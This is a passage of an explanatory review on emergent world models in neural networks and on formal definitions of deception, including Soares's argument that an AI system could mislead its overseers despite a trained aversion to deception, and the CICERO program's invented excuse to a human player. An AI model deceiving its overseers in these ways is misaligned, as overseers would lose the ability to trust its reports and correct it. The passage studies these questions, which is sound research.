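Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network received only lists of the squares played, never the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. On new games its first choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another network on games that used only three of the four possible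 opening moves. It still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the board's squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent they got wrong on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong at best, but about 26 per cent on the untrained network. A powerful probe might compute the board from the moves by itself, but if this one had done so, it would also have succeeded on the untrained network.

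The researchers then picked a square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They had to repeat the change in several layers because later layers still had access to information about the original board. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move omitted as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with the 2.68 it would have averaged if its predictions hadn't changed.

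They did the same with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned about these boards from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from internal variables for the discs.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was too complex for a linear probe. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same network. A linear probe has trouble detecting whether a disc is black or white, but it can detect whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher was looking for the wrong description of the world.

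### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The Othello network doesn't try to win. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that does pursue a goal, in the puzzle game Sokoban. A player pushes boxes around walls onto marked targets. The player can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

The agent learned from 250 million moves of play, and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game. It runs three rounds of internal computation before each move, and it solves more puzzles if it has extra time before starting. This improvement suggests planning, but complicated rules of thumb might also produce it.

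Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if ever. Linear probes given only the 32 numbers associated with a square predicted both facts far better than probes given the board itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares traced connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

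For the alteration test, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for a suitable direction to the first square of the long one. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for changes to each of the agent's three layers:

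| Change to the activity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, weights from the probe | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, weights from the probe | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random weights | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The results show that the routes are plans guiding the agent over many moves. Bush and colleagues also require a planning agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. It is less certain that this agent does so, because the evidence is mainly a set of examples in which it seems to give up an unworkable route for a better one. The probes also reveal only what will happen given what the agent is going to do, whereas a world model, in the sense used here, would have to cover every available action.

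An agent trained without an explicit model can still develop something like one. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents trained without an explicit model can learn to plan in environments generally.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

A network's ability to make legal moves in a game is weak evidence that it has a model of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program with no information about the board can pick a column at random and make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

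Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained networks on routes between pairs of intersections, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random wandering. All three then produced valid routes for new pairs at least 96 per cent of the time. The first found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

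Vafa and colleagues devised two stricter tests. The first compares two different routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network with the right map should allow the same continuations after both. The second compares two routes that reach different intersections or have different destinations. If a continuation is possible after only one of them, the network should allow it after that route and not the other. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave each step in it a probability above one per cent.

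| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe reads the intersection | Same continuations from the same place | Differences found between places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The test of sameness is strict, because the network fails if it allows even one continuation after one route but not after the other. But there was other evidence that the networks lacked a coherent map. The researchers drew a map from 6,400 routes produced by the third network, using a method that kept to real streets for as long as it could. The map included streets running in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. When the researchers added mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the method produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors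 don't explain the strange streets.

The researchers then introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to the destination. With a one per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the first network fell from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training routes had about 40 entries on average, so about a third of its routes would have included a detour, and a single detour must usually have made a route invalid. With a ten per cent chance, 8 per cent of routes were valid.

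The third network did far better. It still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half of its turns were replaced at random, and 74 per cent of the time when three quarters were. It had been trained on random routes, which included places that no sensible driver would go and ways back from them. It also had far more training data. Its map was incoherent too, which complicates the claim that an incoherent map makes a network fragile. A network can apparently recover from detours with a map that is only partly right.

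Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two of the Othello networks from 2022. The one trained on random games did well, and detours hardly affected it. The one trained on championship games failed both the tests and the detours, even though a probe could read the board from its activity about as well as from the other network's. The taxi results therefore don't overturn the Othello study, but they do show that a probe can succeed even when the network's world model is poor.

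### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would get as far as Newton.

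Researchers trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planets circling a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it a little more on new tasks. They reasoned that a system with a Newtonian model should easily learn tasks whose answers depend simply on masses, relative positions and velocities. In 100 such tasks, the network often gave similar answers for very different solar systems and different answers for very similar ones.

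They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, then used a formula-searching program to find the law that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't involve distance. When a comparison system received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

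Part of this test was harder than it looks because the training data contained little information about the mass of a light planet. That mass affects the force on the planet but hardly affects its path. The lack of information about mass doesn't explain the laws that omit distance, because the network received every planet's position.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the network failed. As its subtitle indicates, it looks for an answer in inductive biases, features of a network or its training that favour some solutions over others. An earlier result also points to inductive biases. Vafa and colleagues mention a network from 2023 that did recover the law of gravitation from orbits, after researchers had built Newton's laws of motion into its design.

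### How a poor model can perform well

The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so each followed an ellipse. A network could predict their positions by continuing each ellipse, as Kepler did, without computing any forces. A network given only efficient taxi routes can likewise do well without information about most wrong turns.

In Othello, two different boards can have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues took a network that had been trained to predict moves and trained it further to report the whole board. The boards it reported were often wrong but still had the right legal moves. Like the odd-or-even regulator, the network had retained the distinctions that its original task required.

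A detour or a new task reveals that information is missing because the network then needs it. The taxi networks performed well at only one kind of task, so they don't contradict the theorem that general agents contain world models.

A network may also fail to use a good model when it learns something new. In the 2025 study, the researchers assigned a random 0 or 1 to each Othello board and trained networks on a few examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer whenever two sequences of moves lead to the same position. A transformer, the type of network in the 2022 study, did so 70 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for an untrained one. This is compatible with the alteration results, because an internal board can control a network's choice of moves even if further training doesn't build on it.

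### What should count as a learned world model

Vafa and colleagues judge whether a network has a world model by how the network behaves. The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues instead concerns what is inside the network, and it adds several conditions, partly to exclude trivial cases.

Their condition that a model be *learned*, not just readable from the input, excludes a record of which Othello squares are occupied, because the list of moves already contains that information. The colours of the discs are a better candidate, since they depend on every capture so far. A model is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output either. Information about whether a review is favourable is therefore not emergent in a network whose job is to report it, and finding it there is no surprise.

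A model is *causal* if it helps to determine the output. Li and colleagues' example is a network from 2017 that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network produced favourable text when they fixed the unit at one value and unfavourable text when they fixed it at another. This unit didn't determine every character, so the model was causal but not complete. Lastly, a model is *local* if it works only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

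They also allow that a network could combine a world model with crude shortcuts, and note that later studies found such shortcuts in the Othello network. On this view, a network trained on taxi routes might contain a model of the car's current position even though its routes fit no possible map. To find out whether that model affected the network's output, researchers would have to alter the network's internal activity.

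Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "world model". Zhu calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and adopts a broad definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The Othello network's representation of the board easily meets that definition. It would not meet the one used by Richens and colleagues, who require a world model to predict how the environment changes, not just represent its current state.

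Richens and colleagues also see a risk of circularity in tests that change an agent's internal picture of the world and require it to adapt its behaviour sensibly. They regard this requirement as equivalent to assuming that the agent performs well under changes to its environment. By the 2024 theorem, such an agent must already have a causal model, so researchers who assume that the agent will adapt are assuming the causal model they wanted to prove it has.

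This objection is fair if adaptation is merely assumed, but the Othello and Sokoban experiments measured it. After the alteration, the Othello network could have kept predicting the old moves, and the Sokoban agent could have kept to the short route. The objection matters more when an alteration fails, because the network may have no model, or it may have one but respond badly to a state it has never been in.

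Richens and colleagues also warn that part of the model may be in the probe rather than the network, since the researcher trains the probe on the right answers. Comparisons with untrained networks reduce this worry but don't remove it. Inferring a model from an agent's behaviour avoids the problem, but they concede that this can miss knowledge that the agent has but fails to act on, for example because it plans badly. A probe might find that knowledge.

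### Larger models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and that different models learned similar features. They consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies provided that the models represent the board internally.

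Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study had less encouraging results for language models. It tested eight of them on puzzles about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, GPT-4 allowed the same further clues only 21 per cent of the time. A version of Qwen 1.5 scored highest on this test, at 53 per cent. Developers have since replaced all these models with far more capable ones, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

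*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method of alteration to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights. It studies structures that form as a model processes a particular prompt, and concludes that they support the model's inferences. These structures would be local models in Li and colleagues' sense.

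According to *Lagged Coupling* (2026), internal representations become readable before they influence the output. If so, a probe could find a fact in a partly trained network before the network uses it. In the Sokoban agent, readable plans developed together with the ability to benefit from extra time, though Bush and colleagues didn't report altering the plans at each stage of training.

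## Arguments about what a deceiver has to represent

Just as a network that plays Othello has to keep track of the discs, a deceiver might seem to need a model of the mind it influences, and perhaps some grasp of its own dishonesty. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed exact conditions for deception that differ in how much they require of the deceiver.

### Signals that pay the sender

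The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted a theory of signals that would apply even to bacteria, so he defined deception without mentioning minds. His 2010 definition uses *sender–receiver games*, in which the world is in one of several states and only the sender can see which. The sender sends a signal, the receiver chooses an action, and each gains an amount that depends on the state and the action.

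Let P(s) be the probability of state s before the receiver gets signal m, and P(s | m) its probability afterwards. For Skyrms, a signal m is misleading in state s if

P(s | m) < P(s), or P(s′ | m) > P(s′) for some other state s′.

A signal is deceptive if it makes the truth look less likely or some falsehood look more likely, and the sender sends it systematically and gains by it at the receiver's expense. These probabilities depend only on how common each state is and how often senders use each signal in that state, so neither the sender nor the receiver needs beliefs.

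Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain why a definition of deception can require a benefit to the sender instead of an intention to mislead. Any definition has to exclude accidents, and either requirement does so. If a misleading signal benefits the sender, natural selection or learning will reinforce it, which explains why the sender keeps sending it. Fallis and Lewis also agree with Skyrms that a deceiver need not produce an outright belief. For example, a big bet at poker may only make an opponent doubtful enough to fold.

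But they think Skyrms's test for misleading signals is too broad. They illustrate one of his games with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, each equally often. A male has to choose where to mate without seeing which type the female is. In the table, the first number is her gain and the second is his:

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
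| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another. After the first signal, the male's best choice is the beach, which gives him 8, while dry land or water would give him 5 on average. If the female is amphibious, she has deceived him by Skyrms's definition. Her signal has raised the probability that she is terrestrial from a third to a half, and she gains 10 while he gets 8. If he had known her type, she would have gained 2 and he could have had 10.

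Yet her signal amounts to "I am terrestrial or amphibious", which is true, and it has raised the probability of the truth from a third to a half. Fallis and Lewis deny that such a signal is misleading. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay with a similar approach, avoids the problem by measuring accuracy as the logarithm of the probability that the receiver gives to the true state. By that measure, the female has made the male's information more accurate, even though she has withheld information.

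Males as a group also do better with these signals, gaining 8.7 per encounter on average, compared with 6.7 if there were no signals and they always chose the water. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez raises a related problem for Skyrms's theory and others that define deception by its effects. He treats sender and receiver as joint managers of a communication channel, each with a separate measure of how much an error matters. Some perfectly cooperative ways of running the channel then count as deceptive under these theories.

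Skyrms's measure of benefit is also doubtful, because it compares the sender's gain with what she would get if the receiver knew the truth. Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females now each have their own signal, but send the other type's signal two times in nine. An amphibious female who sends the terrestrial signal does mislead, since she lowers the probability of the truth from a third to two ninths. She gains 10, which is again more than the 2 she would get if the male knew her type. But the male goes to the beach after either signal, so her own signal would also have gained her 10. Fallis and Lewis also reject this part of the definition, though they keep the general view that deceiving means sending a misleading signal and benefiting from it.

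On that view, a deceiver needs to contain only a rule for when to send each signal. Some process, such as selection or learning, must also keep that rule in place because it benefits the deceiver.

### Systematic false beliefs

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition deliberately does not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals. They think the relevant question for reducing risk is whether the system behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human.

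Park and colleagues do, however, think there are good arguments that current AI systems have beliefs and goals. Many philosophers are functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. On one version, a system has beliefs and goals if we need them to explain its behaviour. Park and colleagues give the example of CICERO, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. After a ten-minute outage, it told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They explain this message by a goal of winning the game through building trust. But a program that had learned from human players' messages might produce such an excuse without any plan to build trust.

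Other philosophers require inner states that have content and cause behaviour. Park and colleagues leave open whether AI systems have such states, but argue that even someone who doubts it needs some notion of deception. If chatbots only play roles, some of those roles are deceptive. If they only predict the next word, some of their predictions leave readers with true beliefs and others with false ones, and researchers can test which predictions do which.

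Park and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to one of their own examples. Language models sometimes repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. Park and colleagues include this because the models are imitating text, not pursuing the truth. But they also say that the false beliefs must be a means to the outcome pursued instead of the truth, and a model would imitate text just as well if no reader believed the claim about knuckles.

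Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, try to separate deception from errors that happen to benefit the sender. They look for three signs of deception: a signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it keeps recurring in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. A chatbot that invents an impressive reference once and happens to please a user has made an error, whereas one that reliably invents references where they win trust is deceiving.

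A researcher could check for all three signs without looking inside the system. But the formal definition in the same paper also requires that the receiver's belief differ from the *sender's* belief. This fits badly with the stated aim of defining deception by its effects, because under that definition a system with no belief about the matter could never deceive anyone.

### Intention without looking inside

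Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) do require an intention, but they define it by what an agent would do if circumstances were different. They describe a game as a causal model whose variables include chance events, each agent's decisions and each agent's gains. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions roughly as follows:

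- An agent *believes* something if it acts as though it had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false.
- An agent *intends* to cause an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing its policy. If the outcome were going to happen anyway, the agent would be willing to switch to some alternative policy.
- A sender *deceives* a receiver about something if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the thing in question, and the sender does not believe it.

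Their first example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and can either defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 if the opponent does not attack. It also gains 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

The signaller does best by always defending, because an opponent who attacks only after a retreat will then never attack. The signaller gains 3 when strong and 2 when weak, or 2.9 on average. An honest signaller would retreat when weak, be attacked and gain only 1, which would lower its average to 2.8.

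The test for intention is to suppose that the opponent will never attack, whatever the signaller does. The honest policy then gains 3 every time, so the signaller would switch to it. This means that the signaller defended when weak in order to prevent an attack. The opponent acts as if the signaller were strong and would attack if it saw that the signaller was weak, so it has a false belief whenever the signaller is weak.

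The signaller meets the condition on its own belief because it has no belief about its strength. It defends whether it is strong or weak, so nothing it does depends on its strength, and by the definition it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. The condition requires only that a deceiver lack the belief it causes in others. The signaller can therefore deceive without tracking the truth, as Michael did when he persuaded Gertrude that a bridge was safe without having any opinion about the bridge.

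By Skyrms's definition, however, a weak signaller that defends does not deceive its opponent. The signaller always defends, so seeing it defend leaves the probability that it is strong at 0.9. The signal carries no information and therefore cannot mislead. On this view, a weak signaller hides its weakness but tells the opponent nothing false. The disagreement is about whether keeping someone in a false belief counts as deceiving them, and neither answer depends on what the signaller represents.

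In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, the sender does need to track the truth. It sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and sends a report to a receiver, who bets on the number. Usually both gain if the bet is right, but one time in ten the sender gains more if the receiver bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. The deceptive policy is to report that next number on those occasions, which requires knowing the true number just as honesty does. The false belief this sender needs to create depends on the true number, whereas the war game's signaller always needs its opponent to hold the same belief.

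The researchers trained agents on both games, and without safeguards the agents learned the deceptive policies. The researchers then added a program that checked each new policy against the definition in every possible state of the game and rejected any that deceived. With this check, the agents learned the best honest policy in both games. The checking program contained the category of deception, and the agents did not need that category to deceive or to stop deceiving.

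Sahbane and colleagues note that these definitions refer only to behaviour. The intention is therefore encoded in behaviour, but an observer has to know what the agent would do if others responded differently. A rule that could never change would have no intentions, even if it regularly misled people. If a rule is fixed in use, but training would have made it different had people responded differently, it is less clear whether to attribute the intention to the rule or to the training that produced it.

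Definitions written in formal logic can be more demanding. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) surveys several of them. Some require only that the deceiver bring about a false belief. Another includes the condition I_i B_j p, meaning that agent i intends agent j to believe p. Intending only that the hearer act in some way would not meet this condition. But like the traditional definition of lying, the condition does not require the deceiver to think of the act as deceiving.

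### A constructed example: "durable" or "standard"

A small constructed example can show exactly what a successful deceiver needs. A program in an online shop describes each item as either "durable" or "standard". Half the items are good and half are poor, and "durable" is false of the poor ones. Half the buyers are novices and half are experts. For every item and buyer, "durable" leads to a sale with probability 0.6 and "standard" with probability 0.2.

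Each sale earns 10. If the program has sold an expert a poor item as "durable", the expert returns it half the time, and each return costs 20. A sale of this kind therefore earns 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 on average. The table gives the average earnings per visit:

| Buyer and item | "Durable" | "Standard" |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, good item | 6 | 2 |
| Novice, poor item | 6 | 2 |
| Expert, good item | 6 | 2 |
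| Expert, poor item | 0 | 2 |

Always printing "durable" earns (6 + 6 + 6 + 0)/4 = 4.5 per visit. Describing every item honestly earns (6 + 2 + 6 + 2)/4 = 4. The best policy prints "durable" for every novice, but for experts only when the item is good, and earns (6 + 6 + 6 + 2)/4 = 5.

The program needs no information about quality to lie to novices. "Durable" is the better description for a novice whether the item is good or poor, so an engineer could disconnect the program's record of quality whenever a novice visited and its descriptions would stay the same. The program needs that record only to avoid lying to experts.

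The program gains nothing from detecting only whether the buyer is an expert or only whether the item is poor. "Durable" earns 3 on average with expert buyers, and also 3 on average for poor items, while "standard" earns 2. In both cases the program does best to print "durable" every time, which earns 4.5 on average. It can average 5 only if it can detect when an expert buyer is looking at a poor item, the one combination where "standard" earns more.

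The program could find the best policy by trying both descriptions in all four situations and keeping a running average for each combination. None of the resulting eight numbers would stand for what a buyer believes, though they would carry information about how buyers respond. If an engineer lowered the number for "durable" with a novice and a poor item from 6 to 1, the program would print "standard" in that situation, so the number is an internal variable.

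No step uses a category of lying. An observer could group the two situations in which "durable" is false, but this grouping would not help the program earn more. The program already has the item and the word, which together determine whether the description is false. If it relied on the category and ignored who the buyer was, it would treat a lie that earns 6 the same as a lie that earns 0. It would then print "durable" every time, because the average of 3 is more than 2.

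The formal accounts demand different things of this program, and they disagree about whether it deceives a novice when it describes a poor item as "durable":

| Account | What it demands of the deceiver | Does the program deceive the novice? |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | A rule for sending signals that pays | Depends on what the novice knows about the rule |
| Park and colleagues | A pattern of causing false beliefs that serves some other outcome | Yes |
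| Chen and colleagues | A signal that pays, and a belief that differs from the receiver's | Yes, if the record of quality counts as a belief |
| Ward and others | A policy adopted because of the hearer's decision, and no belief in what the hearer comes to believe | Yes |
| Logical definitions with I_i B_j p | An intention about the hearer's belief | No, because it tracks only earnings |

Skyrms's verdict depends on how the novice arrives at her probabilities. If she knows that the program prints "durable" for every novice, she learns nothing from the word, and the chance that the item is good stays at a half. If she knows only how often the program uses each word with buyers in general, "durable" raises that chance to two thirds, because the item is good in two of the three situations in which the program prints it. The lie misleads her because she misunderstands how the program treats novices.

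The example shows that successful lying does not always require a concept of lying, but it is a very easy case. The program has only two words, its buyers never ask questions, and it can learn from as many failed sales as it needs. In a long conversation, a table with a separate number for every possible exchange would be far too big, and a deceiver would have good reason to track what the hearer thinks.

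A category of lying would also become useful if the rules changed. Suppose the owner starts fining the program 5 for every false description. "Durable" then earns 1 with a novice and a poor item, so "standard" is better. If the program also uses words like "waterproof" and "handmade", it would need more fines to learn the same lesson about each word. A category covering all false descriptions would let it apply what it learned about "durable" to the others.

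### Soares's argument about deceptive thoughts

The shop's owner might prefer to prevent the lies directly, by making the program unable to print "durable" for a poor item. But suppose "our most popular model" is true of one of the poor items and sells it to novices with probability 0.5. The program will find that this phrase earns 5, compared with 2 for "standard", so misleading novices is still more profitable even though the owner has blocked one way of doing it.

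Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, makes a similar argument about much more capable systems. He was responding to AI researchers who thought that training a system not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working. One can set out his argument as follows:

1. Deceiving the people who oversee an AI system will often help it to achieve its objectives. This is a fact about the world, and it remains true whatever thoughts the system has learned to avoid.
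2. A system that can solve difficult new problems has general methods for finding useful facts and acting on them.
3. Training against deception gives the system an aversion to the kinds of thoughts that it has learned to class as deceptive.
4. Its general methods include simplifying a problem and restating it in other terms. None of these methods is deceptive in itself, and a system that avoided combining them in new ways would be crippled.
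5. So the methods may eventually combine to produce a plan that deceives its overseers but contains no thought that the aversion covers.

Soares tells a story about an AI system whose aversion to deception keeps blocking its plans for laboratory work. The system restates the problem abstractly and finds a plan that misleads the people in charge. Soares calls the story fanciful and says that real systems will think in stranger ways, but he expects any set of methods powerful enough for such work to have some weakness of this kind. He also thinks that good behaviour in an early system is weak evidence about later ones, because the early system lacks the abstract methods that would get around its aversion.

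If the argument is right, a system with an aversion to plans it classes as deceptive could still deceive without classing its plan that way. Training could make this more likely by discouraging only the plans that the system does class as deceptive.

The argument is valid as a claim about what *may* happen, but it does not show how likely that is. The likelihood depends mostly on the third step, because an aversion learned from a few crude examples will cover much less than one learned from many varied ones. It takes experiments, rather than a story, to find out how far such an aversion extends to new situations.

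### Two ways out, and a reflective agent

Soares does not think the problem is impossible. One solution is to make the first premise false by building a system that would not further its goals by deceiving its operators. However thoroughly that system considered deceiving them, it would correctly conclude that it should not.

A change in how novices behave would be enough to make the shop's descriptions honest. Suppose novices returned a share r of the poor items they had bought as "durable". Describing a poor item to a novice as "durable" would then earn 0.6 × (10 − 20r), which is less than 2 if r is more than a third. Honest description would become the best policy, and the program would find it by keeping the same running averages, without an aversion to lying or a category for it. But this works only if enough buyers discover the lie and return the item, so a falsehood that nobody can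 detect would still be profitable.

The other solution is to ensure that the system never puts its thoughts together in a way that exploits the benefits of deception. Soares believes most people have this in mind when they expect honesty to be easy to train. He thinks it would require understanding the system's thinking deeply enough to notice when harmless methods were starting to combine into something deceptive, not just penalizing deception that is obvious in training.

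Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, commented on a draft that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train systems to report their own internal workings faithfully, which is different from punishing deceptive behaviour. He also thought the story showed a system failing to understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who did propose simply penalizing deception. He argued that training a system to report on itself would run into a similar problem, because a system can fully understand its own workings and still not care about reporting them. Xu also wondered why the easiest way round the aversion would be an abstract restatement rather than something more ordinary. Soares agreed that this was a fair question but did not settle it.

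In the story, the system applies all its intelligence to the laboratory work, while its honesty is only a reflex. Another objection, from a reader of the published post, was that a system with an explicit desire to act with integrity, which it endorsed on reflection, would apply its intelligence to honesty as well. It would search its own plans for ways they might mislead people, and be glad to find them in time.

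A second reader pointed out that the aversion could also cover attempts to get around it. The reader imagined a business whose managers refuse to break certain rules. Someone suggests turning a decision into an abstract search problem and hiring contractors to carry out whatever solution it produces, so that nobody in the firm does anything wrong. A colleague objects that this just evades the rules. A system that reasoned like the colleague would not search for a misleading plan, though it might still find one by accident.

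Other readers doubted that training could produce such a system. One expected the system to treat its aversions as obstacles, because "avoid deception" covers a vast and poorly defined range of acts, while an engineering goal is a single concrete result. Another thought that keeping the aversion effective under every restatement would take the system's full intelligence, and so would be as hard as giving it any other goal people wanted it to have.

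The first reader replied that two conflicting goals can coexist, and gave the example of an agent that maximises

log A + log B,

where A and B measure how well it achieves each goal. If it has a fixed amount of effort to divide between them, it does best to split the effort equally. Giving 90 per cent to one goal would lower the total, because the logarithm falls steeply as the other goal gets close to nothing. This shows that an agent need not abandon honesty just because honesty gets in the way of its work. But it assumes that the agent already values honesty itself, and the sceptics' doubt was whether training would produce that.

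The reflective agent does need a concept of deception, because it has to recognize when a plan in unfamiliar terms is deceptive in the same way as plans it has rejected. The concept may therefore matter more for avoiding deception than for practising it. The shop's program could lie without the concept, but would need it to recognize that "our most popular model" misleads novices in much the same way as "durable" does.

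### What a working plan must still contain

Restating a plan in abstract terms does not change what the plan has to achieve. A plan to mislead someone into acting a particular way has to fit how that person will respond. In Soares's story, the abstract version of the problem still contains elements that stand for the people in charge and their habits.

Economists' theory of persuasion shows this dependence clearly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, describe the standard model, in which a sender chooses a rule π for which signal to send in each state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, updates by Bayes' rule after each signal, and takes the action a* that is then best for the receiver. The sender therefore chooses π to maximise

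E[ u₀(a*, ω) ],

where ω is the state of the world and u₀ is the sender's gain. The receiver's response, a*, is part of the quantity that the sender is trying to maximise.

One of their examples is a professor who writes recommendation letters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a third of the students are strong and that an employer hires anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be strong. If the professor wants as many students hired as possible, he should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, so that exactly half of those he recommends are strong. The employer then hires two thirds of all the students. If the employer required a probability of two thirds, the professor should recommend only a quarter of the weak students, and half of all the students would be hired.

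An observer who saw only which students the professor recommended could work out the employer's standard. If the professor recommends a share q of the weak students, the standard is 1/(1 + 2q). His behaviour therefore encodes the standard, even if he has never thought about it. He might have tried a different share each year and kept the one that got the most students hired.

Trial and error of this kind can't produce a plan that has to work the first time. Soares is worried about such plans, which combine familiar methods in a new way. Unless the plan succeeds by luck, the system must already have information about how the people it misleads will respond, and its choice of plan must depend on that information. So the system should have an internal variable that researchers could look for, even if it has no label for what it is doing.

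Another reader of the post suggested using this kind of information to prevent deception. Deception is a relation between a system and a person, so the system could treat it as a bad consequence of a plan and avoid it through ordinary planning. It would check whether each plan would leave someone with false beliefs, however abstractly the plan was worded.

This would work only if the system predicted what people would believe as well as what they would do. A system that modelled only how often its overseers approved its requests could find a misleading plan without predicting any false belief. The shop's program doesn't predict beliefs either. Before it could check its descriptions this way, someone would have to give it a model of what novices think about an item and make it consult its record of quality when a novice visits.

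## Deception in animals, evolved robots and people

Orchids of the genus *Ophrys* smell like female insects. A male lands on the flower, tries to mate with it, and carries pollen from one flower to the next. If an insect can have a false belief, the flower deceives him in the sense used here, because it benefits from his mistake. Unlike the shop's program, which chose its words to suit the buyer, the flower does the same thing whether or not there is an insect to deceive.

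### Where an orchid keeps its knowledge of bees

The scent has to suit a particular insect. *The Genetic Basis of Pollinator Adaptation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* (Xu, Schlüter and colleagues, 2012) compared species that grow in the same areas and flower at the same time. *O. exaltata* attracts one species of bee and produces many 7-alkenes, which are carbon chains with a double bond at a certain position. *O. sphegodes* attracts another species with alkenes that have the bond elsewhere. Adding the alkenes of *O. sphegodes* to flowers of *O. exaltata* made the bees that *O. exaltata* normally attracts approach and touch the flowers about 40 per cent less often. Adding 7-alkenes to the scent of *O. sphegodes* reduced approaches by its own bees by about 30 per cent and contacts by about 60 per cent.

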